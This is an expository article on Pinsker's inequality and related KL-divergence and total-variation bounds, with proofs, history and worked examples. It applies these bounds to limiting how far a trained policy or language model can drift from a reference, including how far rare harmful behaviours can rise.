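# Pinsker's inequality and KL bounds: measuring how far a policy can move from a reference

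## Policies, references and two measures of distance

Pinsker's inequality is a result in information theory that relates two measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation distance. If the KL divergence is small, any event must have nearly the same probability under both distributions, and the inequality gives an upper bound on the difference. Machine learning researchers use it often because many training methods limit a KL divergence to keep a system close to an earlier version. Pinsker's inequality turns that limit into a bound on how much the system's behaviour can have changed.

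### Policies and reference policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained policies for simulated robots that swim, hop and walk. The situation, or state, of such a robot is the condition of its body at one moment, and the action is what its joints do next. A policy can pick different actions in the same state, so measuring how much it has changed means measuring how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

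A language model is a policy too. Its situation is the prompt plus the text it has already produced, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Two language models can be compared by their next-token distributions at a single position (token-level divergence) or by their distributions over entire responses (sequence-level divergence). These divergences can differ enormously in size.

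Distance needs a starting point, and the reference policy is the policy from which one measures. Three choices are common in practice.

The first reference is the previous iterate. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy gathers data, and the algorithm uses the data to compute a better policy, which gathers the next batch. Schulman and colleagues cap the distance between each policy and the previous one because the old policy's data cover the states it visits, and a policy that behaves very differently will visit other states. Since the reference moves forward every round, the cap limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move over many rounds.

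The rollout policy, which generated the training samples, should be identical to the previous iterate, but in large language-model training it often isn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give three causes. Developers generate text with fast inference software and compute updates with separate training software, which rounds numbers differently. Some models route each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical disturbance can change the route. And when many machines work in parallel, some samples come from an outdated copy of the model. The rollout policy can therefore differ from the previous iterate before the training algorithm has learned anything from the samples.

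Finally, the reference can be a fixed starting model, which is a frozen copy of the system from before a stage of training. Developers who fine-tune language models against a reward signal commonly penalise distance from this copy throughout the run, hoping that the model will keep its general competence and not exploit flaws in the reward. Because the reference stays fixed, the distance accumulates over the run. A reported KL divergence of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these references it was measured from.

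A policy is a family of distributions, one for each state, so measuring the distance between two policies with a single number requires combining the divergences across states. Schulman and colleagues use the largest divergence over all states in their theory. Their practical algorithm uses the average over the states that the old policy visits, because a separate constraint for every state would be unworkable.

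### Total variation distance

In this example, a delivery robot at a corridor junction has three possible actions: go forward, turn or stop. Q is the reference policy and P is the new policy.

| Action | Reference Q | New policy P | P − Q | Natural log of P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.470 |
| Turn | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.693 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 | +1.386 |

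The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| = ½ (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30.

Equivalently, TV is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions, where an event is any set of actions. For the event "the robot stops", the difference is 0.15. The event "the robot does anything but go forward" has probability 0.50 under P and 0.20 under Q, a difference of 0.30, and no event has a larger difference.

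The definitions agree because probabilities sum to one. Any probability that P adds to some actions must come from others, so the sum of absolute differences counts the moved probability twice, and halving corrects for this. The event with the largest gap contains every action whose probability rose and none whose probability fell, so its gap is also the moved probability. TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same action, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change it.

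The event form makes TV useful for describing behaviour. Any behaviour of interest, such as the robot blocking the corridor or the model revealing a password, is an event, and if the TV is 0.30, its probability differs between P and Q by at most 30 percentage points. TV also bounds differences in averages. If each action has a score between 0 and 1, the average scores under P and Q differ by at most the TV.

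TV also describes a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose P or Q, draws one action from the chosen policy, and shows it to an observer, who knows both tables and must guess which policy acted. The best strategy is to answer "P" on seeing a turn or a stop and "Q" on seeing the robot go forward. This is right half the time when P acted and 80% of the time when Q did, or 65% overall, which is the 50% from blind guessing plus half the TV. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove that in general the two error probabilities of the best one-sample test add up to 1 − TV. In the robot's case they are 0.50 and 0.20. A TV near zero therefore means that no observer can do much better than chance at telling from a single action which policy is running.

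One event is enough to show that a TV is large. Li and colleagues illustrate the routing problem with a token that has probability 0.9 under the rollout policy and 0.001 under the policy in training. These probabilities differ by 0.899, so the TV at that position is at least that large, whatever the probabilities of the other tokens. TV is at most 1, so the two policies are almost as far apart as possible at that position, even though they are supposed to be the same model.

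### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. With base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. For the robot,

KL(P‖Q) = 0.50 × (−0.470) + 0.30 × 0.693 + 0.20 × 1.386 ≈ 0.250 nats.

Exchanging the two policies flips the sign of each logarithm and takes the average under Q instead:

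KL(Q‖P) = 0.80 × 0.470 + 0.15 × (−0.693) + 0.05 × (−1.386) ≈ 0.203 nats.

Individual terms in the KL sum may be negative, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), which is why mathematicians call KL a divergence and reserve "distance" for quantities like TV.

KL divergence also applies to the guessing game when the observer can watch more than one action. Each action a multiplies the odds of P against Q by P(a)/Q(a). KL(P‖Q) is the average logarithm of this factor when P is acting, so it measures the average evidence per action in favour of P. At 0.250 nats per action, an observer who starts from even odds needs to see the robot make about twelve visits to the same junction before the expected log-odds correspond to odds of twenty to one.

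Evidence of this kind need not be symmetric. Polyanskiy and Wu compare a fair coin with a trick coin that always lands heads. If the coin being tossed is the trick one, each head doubles the odds in its favour, which is one bit of evidence per toss, and the observer grows more confident without ever being certain. If it is the fair one, the first tail proves it. The divergence of the trick coin from the fair one is therefore 1 bit, while that of the fair coin from the trick one is infinite.

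KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever P sometimes takes an action a that Q never takes, because the ratio P(a)/Q(a) then has a zero denominator. If the robot's reference Q changes so that it never stops, with probabilities 0.80 for forward, 0.20 for turn and 0 for stop, its TV from P is still 0.30. But KL(P‖Q) is now infinite, because the new policy P stops one time in five and the reference never does. KL(Q‖P) is only 0.295 nats.

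So the direction of a KL limit matters. An upper limit on KL(new‖reference) rules out actions that the reference would never take. An upper limit on KL(reference‖new) allows such actions, but stops the new policy from dropping an action that the reference sometimes takes. Both conventions are in use. Schulman and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, put the reference first, while *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a method for training language models, puts the new policy first in its constraint.

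The KL divergence between language models is rarely infinite, because they normally give every token nonzero probability, but it can still be large. If a token had probability one in a million under the reference and has probability 0.2 under the new policy, that token alone contributes about 2.4 nats to KL(new‖reference).

### Why both measures are needed

TV is the quantity that describes behaviour, but KL is easier to optimise, which is part of the reason people use it. Training adjusts a policy by following slopes, and the absolute values in TV have a kink wherever the two probabilities are equal. When an update starts from the reference, every term is at its kink. KL is smooth there, and close to the reference it behaves like a squared distance.

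KL is also easier to compute than TV. Language-model software already computes log-probabilities, and the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging that sum over responses sampled from the first policy gives an estimate of the sequence-level KL. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel, 2024) shows that computing the exact TV over whole sequences is intractable in general (as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula), even when each sequence is just a series of independent biased coin flips. The KL divergence for the same coin flips is a sum with one term per flip.

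The remaining reason is that KL is additive. By its chain rule, which Han (2026) derives in two lines in *Information Theory for Statistics and Learning*, the divergence over a sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step. TV has no such rule. For n independent steps, *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) shows that the per-step TVs determine the total TV only to within a factor of order √n, and that no bounds built from those TVs alone can do better in the worst case.

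TV can still be used in training. The algorithm in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures either TV or KL between the rollout policy and the policy in training at each token, and blocks updates that would push the policy past a threshold. TV works well enough for this because checking a threshold doesn't require a gradient, and TV at a single position is only a sum over the vocabulary. It is harder to use as the objective itself or over a long sequence.

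Hence the usual division of labour, in which the algorithm controls KL and the guarantee concerns TV. Pinsker's inequality joins them:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ).

For the robot, a KL of 0.250 nats gives an upper bound of 0.354 on TV, whose true value is 0.30. Because TV is symmetric, the bound also holds with KL taken in the other direction, where 0.203 nats gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.318. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* uses this symmetry to reverse the order of the policies while keeping the guarantee. TV does not give a similar upper bound on KL. In the earlier example of the robot that never used to stop, TV was 0.30 and KL was infinite.

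Papers on training routinely make this substitution. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) first states its constraint as a cap on TV, then uses Pinsker's inequality to justify a cap on KL as an alternative. Schulman and colleagues made the same substitution in 2015 with a weaker inequality, TV² ≤ KL, which would give the robot a looser TV ceiling of 0.50.

### Who chooses within the allowed distance

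A KL budget is the largest KL divergence from the reference that a policy is allowed, or the amount it has already used. The distributions within the budget form a KL ball around the reference. Pinsker's inequality holds for every distribution in the ball, but it does not determine which one is chosen, since that depends on who is choosing and for what purpose.

In reinforcement learning, the learner searches the ball around the reference policy for the policy with the highest estimated reward. The search is limited to this ball because the estimate is built from the reference policy's data and becomes less reliable with distance from that policy. Researchers call the set of policies for which the estimate remains good enough a trust region. Even without an adversary, the learner will use the allowed distance to favour the actions with the highest estimated reward, including an action whose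 estimate is wrong.

In robust decision-making, a planner has a probability model of the world that she suspects is somewhat wrong. She imagines an adversary who can replace it with any distribution in a KL ball around it, and she looks for the decision with the best worst-case result. The KL budget, which is the radius of the ball, expresses how much she distrusts her model.

If stopping earns the robot a reward, a learner with a given budget will raise the probability of stopping as far as the ball permits. An adversary with the same reference and budget will raise it to the same level if stopping is the failure the planner fears.

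## Pinsker's inequality: proof, tightness and limits

Pinsker's inequality holds for any two probability distributions P and Q on the same set of outcomes, however many outcomes there are. It has two equivalent forms:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ) and KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)².

Written as KL ≥ 2TV², Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on the KL divergence for a shift of a given size in total variation (TV). Moving 10 percentage points of probability requires at least 0.02 nats, and moving 20 points requires at least 0.08. Because TV is squared, cutting a KL limit to a quarter only halves the upper bound on TV.

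Papers state the inequality with different constants, mostly because they measure the distance differently. Many use the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute differences without the factor of one half. It is twice the TV and ranges from 0 to 2. With V as the L1 distance, the inequality becomes KL ≥ ½V², which is how *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszar's f-divergences. Part I* states it. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence as a Function*, call the L1 sum "total variation distance". Mixing the conventions can produce a false statement. For example, the delivery robot's L1 distance is 0.60, well above the upper bound of 0.354 that √(KL/2) gives for its TV. The easiest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check whether its distance has a maximum of 1 or 2. The formula also needs the KL in nats, not bits.

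### The proof

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof of Pinsker's inequality from Yihong Wu's lecture notes. The proof reduces any pair of distributions to a pair of biased coins, then compares the coins using calculus.

The reduction starts from the event E whose probability differs most between P and Q. Write p for its probability under P and q for its probability under Q, so that the TV is |p − q|. For the robot, E is "anything but go forward", with p = 0.50 and q = 0.20. Now merge all the outcomes in E into one and all the others into another, as if an observer could see only whether E happened. The TV between the merged distributions is still |p − q|, so merging has cost nothing there. The KL divergence between them is

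k(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and it cannot be larger than the original KL(P‖Q).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which is also the starting point of *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018). Transforming an observation by merging outcomes, rounding numbers or discarding details can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. For merging, this follows from the chain rule. An observer can learn the robot's action in two stages, first whether E happened and then which action it was. The full KL is the KL of the first stage plus the average KL of the second, which is never negative. When the robot doesn't go forward, it turns 60% of the time under P and 75% under Q. That difference contributes 0.027 nats to the total of 0.250, and merging discards it, leaving 0.223.

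It remains to show that k(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². Fix p and define f(x) = p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x). Then k(p, q) is exactly f(p) − f(q), and the slope of f at x is (p − x)/(x(1 − x)). A difference between two values of a function is the integral of its slope, so

k(p, q) = ∫ (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) dx ≥ 4 ∫ (p − x) dx = 2(p − q)²,

with both integrals running from q to p. The inequality in the middle holds because x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, a value it reaches at x = ½. If p is smaller than q, the integrals run backwards over a negative quantity and the signs cancel. The cases where p or q is exactly 0 or 1 are easy to check separately.

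Together, the two steps give 2 TV² = 2(p − q)² ≤ k(p, q) ≤ KL(P‖Q). For the robot, these quantities are 0.18, 0.223 and 0.250. So most of the gap between its true TV of 0.30 and the upper bound of 0.354 comes from the calculus step, and the rest from the merging step.

Because TV is symmetric, Pinsker's inequality can use the smaller of the two KL divergences when both are known, as Sason (2018) does in *On f-Divergences*. When the robot's reference never stops, KL(new‖reference) is infinite and gives no bound, but KL(reference‖new) is 0.295 nats, so the TV is at most 0.384.

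Canonne also gives a proof that works with averages rather than events. It rests on the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which implies that for any score s and any positive number λ,

λ E_P[s] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(λs)],

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q. If s lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma limits the last term to λ E_Q[s] + λ²/8. Rearranging gives

E_P[s] − E_Q[s] ≤ KL(P‖Q)/λ + λ/8.

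The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(8 KL), where it equals √(KL/2). Setting s to 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise gives Pinsker's inequality.

### History

In the usual account, which Canonne gives, Pinsker proved a version with a weaker constant, and then Csiszár, Kullback and Kemperman independently found the sharp one. *L'héritage de Marco Schützenberger en statistiques et théorie de l'information* (Rioul, 2024) gives a more complicated history, which is easiest to follow with the inequality written as KL ≥ c·TV², where the sharp constant is c = 2.

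Pinsker's 1960 book doesn't state KL ≥ c·TV² for any constant c. It has two other inequalities that combine to give TV ≤ KL + 10√KL, and Verdú worked out in 2014 that these imply only c = 1/102. McKean published c = 1/e in 1966. In the same year Csiszár stated c = 2 but proved only c = ¼. He proved c = 2 in 1967. Kullback's paper also appeared in 1967, and Kemperman's derivation followed in 1968.

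Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a French doctor and mathematician, had the sharp constant before any of them. His doctoral thesis of 1953 proves the two-outcome case, together with the best possible next term:

KL ≥ 2 TV² + (4/9) TV⁴.

Merging reduces every other case to this one, so most of the proof existed seven years before Pinsker's book. Kullback drew on the thesis, so his discovery was not quite independent, but he printed 4/3 in place of 4/9. Vajda noticed the mistake, and Kullback published a correction in 1970.

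### Near-even coins and rare outcomes

The constant c = 2 is the largest that works for all distributions, as a pair of coins shows. Suppose one coin is fair and the other lands heads with probability ½ + ε. Their TV is ε, and the KL divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is ½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²)), which is close to 2ε² when ε is small. Pinsker's upper bound on TV is then 0.1010 for ε = 0.1 and 0.010001 for ε = 0.01. With a larger c, the bound would fall below the true TV for small enough ε. The bound is this tight because both coins have a probability of heads near ½, where x(1 − x) is almost exactly ¼ and the calculus step loses almost nothing.

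The bound is much looser when the change is concentrated on rare outcomes. Suppose an action has probability 0.001 under the reference and 0.011 under the new policy, and the other actions shrink in proportion. The TV is 0.01, the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. But KL(new‖reference) is 0.0164 nats for the rare action and only 0.0002 for the coins, so it is 82 times as large for the rare action. For 0.0164 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.091 on the TV, nine times its true value.

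The slack comes from replacing x(1 − x) by ¼. When x is between 0.001 and 0.011, x(1 − x) is below 0.011, so the replacement loses nearly all of the integral. For small changes, k(p, q) is approximately (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), which is 2(p − q)² when q is ½ and about 500(p − q)² when q is 0.001. A KL budget therefore restrains increases in rare behaviours more than Pinsker's inequality implies.

Ordentlich and Weinberger published a refinement in 2005 that recovers part of this, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a simpler proof of it. For an event with reference probability q, they replace the constant 2 by

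φ(q) = log((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q).

This factor is 2 at q = ½, about 4.7 at q = 0.01 and about 6.9 at q = 0.001. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that it is the largest factor that works for every p, and that the limiting case is p = 1 − q. The value 6.9 is far below 500 because the same factor has to hold for a move from 0.001 to 0.999 as well as for a small step.

Bounding the TV this way requires the smallest φ over all events, so the refinement doesn't help if some event has a reference probability of ½. It does help when the reference is nearly certain. If a language model gives one next token a probability of 0.99, every event has probability at most 0.01 or at least 0.99, so φ is at least 4.7 and the upper bound on TV falls by about a third.

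### Above two nats

TV never exceeds 1, and √(KL/2) reaches 1 when the KL is 2 nats, so Pinsker's inequality is vacuous from that point on. For example, any two distributions with a finite KL overlap, but the inequality can't establish this when the KL is 2.01 nats.

Bretagnolle and Huber found a bound in 1978 that doesn't have this defect:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)) ).

The proof uses the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and equals 1 − TV. The sum of the larger probabilities is 1 + TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this product is at least the square of Σ √(P(a)Q(a)). That sum is the average of √(Q/P) under P, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm, so the square of the sum is at least e^(−KL). Hence 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which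 gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). For the robot, the sums are 0.70 and 1.30, their product is 0.91, and e^(−KL) is 0.779. The upper bound on TV is therefore 0.470, which is looser than Pinsker's 0.354.

A weaker form, TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL), appears in Tsybakov's 2009 textbook on nonparametric estimation. It works well for large KL but poorly for small KL, since it still allows a TV of 0.5 when the KL is zero and the distributions are identical. Canonne says he sees no advantage in it. Gerchinovitz and colleagues raise the ½ to about 0.69, which lowers the bound on TV at a KL of 2 nats from 0.932 to 0.906.

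The best possible bound is the largest TV that any pair of distributions with a given KL can have. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, derived a tight explicit relation between TV and KL, which answered a question of Vajda's. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, uses the merging step to reduce the problem to two outcomes. He expresses the best bound as the minimum of a function of one variable, which he could not simplify to a closed formula but which is easy to compute. The last column of the table gives its numerical values.

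| KL (nats) | Pinsker, √(KL/2) | Bretagnolle-Huber, √(1 − e^(−KL)) | Weaker form, 1 − ½e^(−KL) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.505 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.548 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.865 |
| 10 | vacuous | 0.99998 | 0.99998 | 0.99995 |

Up to 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality is within 1% of the best possible bound, so there is little reason to use anything else. Sason puts the crossover with Bretagnolle-Huber at 1.594 nats. Both upper bounds on total variation are about 0.89 there, so neither excludes much by the time Bretagnolle-Huber becomes the tighter one. Bretagnolle-Huber could safely be used everywhere, but below the crossover it is looser than Pinsker's bound, by a factor that approaches its maximum of √2 as the KL goes to zero.

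At 10 nats, the Bretagnolle-Huber ceiling on TV is 0.99998, which is too high to help determine whether a policy has changed its behaviour. The bound is more useful for working out how much evidence an observer needs. Suppose an observer has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with an error probability of at most one in a thousand whichever coin it is. The two error probabilities of the best test add up to 1 − TV, so the TV between the two sequences of tosses must be at least 0.998. Each toss adds 0.0204 nats to the KL, so the observer needs at least 98 tosses by Pinsker's inequality and at least 271 by Bretagnolle-Huber. If the permitted error falls to one in a million, the Bretagnolle-Huber minimum rises to 609, while the Pinsker minimum stays at 98 because it never requires a KL above 2 nats.

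### Bounding KL by TV

Pinsker's inequality has no general converse. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV distance and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. If the robot's reference policy never stops and its new policy stops one time in a million, the TV distance is 0.000001 and KL(new‖reference) is infinite.

Pinsker's inequality can be vacuous even when no token has zero probability, though zeros give the most extreme examples. Suppose a token has probability one in a trillion under a reference language model and 0.1 under the new one, with the other tokens reduced in proportion. The TV is only 0.1, but KL(new‖reference) is 2.44 nats, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

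A converse does exist when the reference gives every outcome at least some minimum probability, Q_min. Sason and Verdú prove that, in terms of TV,

KL(P‖Q) ≤ log( 1 + 2 TV² / Q_min ).

The proof uses the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (P(a) − Q(a))²/Q(a). The average of P/Q under P is 1 + χ², and KL is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so KL ≤ log(1 + χ²). Replacing Q(a) in each denominator with Q_min gives an upper bound on χ². Each absolute difference |P(a) − Q(a)| is at most the TV, and together they sum to twice the TV, so their squares sum to at most 2 TV².

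The robot's original reference gives its least likely action, stopping, a probability of 0.05. With a TV of 0.30, the formula limits the KL to 1.53 nats. This bound is loose, since the true KL is 0.250 nats, but it is much tighter than an earlier bound by Csiszár and Talata, 4 TV²/Q_min, which gives 7.2 nats.

The converse is nearly useless for language models because their vocabularies are so large. With 100,000 possible tokens, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and usually far less. Even in the best case, where the reference gives all tokens equal probability, a TV of 0.01 implies only that the KL is at most about 3.04 nats.

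## What a KL budget says about a particular behaviour

Total variation distance (TV) covers every event, but people who set a KL budget usually worry about a specific quantity, such as a robot's average delay or the chance that a language model reveals a password. Pinsker's inequality limits how much either quantity can change. For a single rare behaviour, the two-coin comparison in its proof gives a much tighter limit, which depends on which policy comes first in the KL divergence.

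### Costs with a bounded range

The average of a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the TV. For a cost with any other lowest and highest value, the limit scales with the difference between them, called the range, so

|E_P[c] − E_Q[c]| ≤ range × TV(P, Q) ≤ range × √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 ).

If going forward adds no delay, turning adds 4 seconds and stopping adds 10, the delivery robot's average delay is 1.1 seconds under the reference and 3.2 seconds under the new policy, an increase of 2.1 seconds. The delays have a range of 10 seconds, so the increase can be up to 3.0 seconds for a TV of 0.30 and up to 3.5 seconds for a KL of 0.250 nats.

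The inequality gives a loose bound when the range of costs is large and the extreme cost is rare. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion adds only $1,000 to the expected loss, but the range is $1 billion, so at 0.1 nats the bound on the increase in expected loss is $224 million.

If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the average score is the rate of harmful responses. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds this rate for a safety-trained model that customers fine-tune on their own data. The rate after fine-tuning is at most the reference model's rate, plus √(2 KL), plus the rate at which an automated filter misses harmful text, where KL is the sequence-level divergence averaged over prompts. This bound is true but loose, because Pinsker's inequality replaces √(2 KL) with √(KL/2), which is half as large, and needs no term for the filter.

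### The two-outcome bound

Let a behaviour have probability q under the reference and p under the new policy. The merging step in the proof of Pinsker's inequality gives

k(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

Pinsker's inequality then replaces k(p, q) with 2(p − q)², which depends only on the difference between p and q and so ignores how small q is. If q is known, we can skip this step and solve numerically for the largest p within the budget. The table shows the results for a behaviour with a reference probability of one in a million.

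| KL budget (nats) | Highest probability if the budget limits KL(new‖reference) | Highest probability if it limits KL(reference‖new) | Pinsker, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 71% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 99.9999% | vacuous |

When KL(new‖reference) is 0.1 nats, the probability of the behaviour can reach about 1.2% under the two-outcome bound. Pinsker's inequality allows 22%, and its refined version, which replaces the factor 2 with φ(q), allows 8.5%. In the $1 billion example, using the two-outcome bound instead of Pinsker's inequality lowers the maximum expected loss from $224 million to about $12 million.

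A probability of 1.2% is still a twelve-thousandfold increase, and a policy can reach it. If the new policy raises the behaviour's probability to p and scales everything else in proportion, its KL from the reference is exactly k(p, q). A policy that always shows the behaviour needs a budget of at least log(1/q), which is 13.8 nats when q is one in a million. It meets this minimum by choosing among the different ways of showing the behaviour just as the reference would.

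Gerchinovitz and colleagues give two simple formulas that bracket the highest probability for any budget up to log(1/q):

KL / log(1/q) ≤ highest p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/q).

For the one-in-a-million behaviour at 1 nat, the two formulas give 7.2% and 12.3%, on either side of the true 9.5%. Both depend on q only through its logarithm, so making the behaviour much rarer in the reference lowers its maximum probability surprisingly little. If developers make a harmful behaviour a thousand times rarer before further training, reducing its reference probability from one in a million to one in a billion, the highest probability it can reach within 0.1 nats falls by less than half, from 1.2% to 0.68%.

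The bound also holds when p and q are the average values of any score between 0 and 1, as Gerchinovitz and colleagues show. They add a coin toss after each action, with the probability of heads equal to the score. Heads is then an ordinary event whose probability is the average score, so the bound applies to it. If a toxicity score averages 0.001 under the reference, a new policy with KL(new‖reference) of 0.1 nats can average at most 0.037, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow 0.225.

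If the KL budget is an average over prompts, the two-outcome bound holds for the behaviour's average rate over those prompts, but not for its rate on each prompt. Suppose the reference produces a behaviour with probability one in a million on every prompt. A policy could make that behaviour certain on one prompt in 140, with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats on each of those prompts, and match the reference on the others. Its average KL divergence would stay within 0.1 nats, and the behaviour's overall rate would be only 0.7%.

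The bound can also be used in reverse, to find the minimum KL implied by a measured change in behaviour. In *Shape it Up!*, a small Llama model gave safe responses to 90.19% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, it gave safe responses to 3.27%, so the harmful-response rate rose from about 9.8% to 96.7%. If those rates are exact, KL(new‖reference) on these prompts must average at least 2.1 nats per response. Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker minimum of 1.5 nats.

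Merging also works for other divergences, some of which bound the probability of rare events more tightly. For example, *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a divergence that limits p to at most a chosen multiple of q plus a remainder.

### Why direction matters for rare harms

If the budget limits KL(reference‖new) instead, the constraint becomes k(q, p) ≤ KL. For a very small q, almost all of k(q, p) comes from the term −log(1 − p), so the highest possible p is close to 1 − e^(−KL). At 0.1 nats this is 9.5%, eight times the limit under KL(new‖reference).

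The starting probability hardly affects how common a behaviour can become. A behaviour that never occurs under the reference can reach 9.5%, and one that occurs once in a thousand outputs can reach 10.0%.

The difference comes from which policy's outputs are averaged over. KL(new‖reference) is an average over the new policy's outputs. When the new policy shows the rare behaviour 1.2% of the time, log-ratios of about 9.4 get 1.2% of the weight in that average, which is enough to use up the budget. KL(reference‖new) is an average over the reference's outputs, and only one in a million of those shows the behaviour, so the increase raises this divergence only indirectly, by making all the other outputs slightly less likely. Giving 9.5% of the probability to a harmful act adds about as much to KL(reference‖new) as giving it to a harmless act that was just as rare.

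Pinsker's inequality hides this because its limit at 0.1 nats is 22 percentage points whichever policy comes first in the KL divergence. Anyone using a KL budget to limit rare harms should therefore check the order of the two policies before the size of the budget.

The stricter direction is a disadvantage when the developers want the rare behaviour. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers training that rewards correct answers and penalises KL(new‖reference). If the reference has zero probability of solving a problem, the penalty rules out every solution, and the best policy for that problem is the reference.

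The roles of the two KL directions are reversed for behaviours that training might remove. The robot's reference policy stops on 5% of its visits to the junction, perhaps because someone is in the way. A new policy that never stops, with the other actions scaled up in proportion, has a KL(new‖reference) of 0.051 nats, so a budget of 0.1 nats in that direction allows the robot to lose the behaviour entirely. Any finite limit on KL(reference‖new) would prevent this, because that divergence is infinite when the new policy never takes an action that the reference sometimes takes.

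### Costs without an upper limit

Many costs and rewards have no natural range. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that most reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, are unbounded by construction. The bounded-cost inequality gives no limit in these cases, so a bound has to come from how often the reference produces extreme values.

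The tool for this is the Donsker-Varadhan formula from Canonne's second proof of Pinsker's inequality, whose full form is also called the Gibbs variational principle. For any function f whose exponential has a finite average under Q,

log E_Q[e^f] = max over all P of ( E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q) ).

To prove it, multiply each probability Q(a) by e^(f(a)) and divide by Z = E_Q[e^f], so that the results sum to one. Call this tilted distribution G. The logarithm of P/G is the logarithm of P/Q, minus f, plus log Z. Averaging under P gives

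KL(P‖G) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q) is at most log Z, and it equals log Z only when P is G. G is therefore the best policy for a learner that maximises expected f minus the KL divergence from the reference. It is the reference with each probability multiplied by e^f and divided by Z. If f is a positive constant on one behaviour and zero elsewhere, G attains the two-outcome bound.

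To bound a cost c, set f to λ(c − E_Q[c]) for a positive number λ. The principle then gives

λ( E_P[c] − E_Q[c] ) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[ e^(λ(c − E_Q[c])) ].

The last term depends only on the reference. A cost is sub-Gaussian under Q, with parameter σ, if this term is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets the condition with equality, so a sub-Gaussian cost is one whose extreme values are no more common, in this sense, than those of some normal distribution. Substituting λ²σ²/2 and then choosing the best λ, as Canonne does for scores between 0 and 1, gives

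|E_P[c] − E_Q[c]| ≤ √( 2σ² KL(P‖Q) ).

The bound has an absolute value because the same argument applies to −c. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) derives the bound the same way, but treats the inequality as a nonnegative parabola in λ, so it doesn't need to choose λ.

As a special case, costs with a bounded range are sub-Gaussian with σ equal to half the range, by Hoeffding's lemma, so the formula again becomes range × √(KL/2). For unbounded costs, the sub-Gaussian bound still limits the change in the average above 2 nats, where Pinsker's inequality is vacuous. With σ = 1, a budget of 8 nats limits it to 4.

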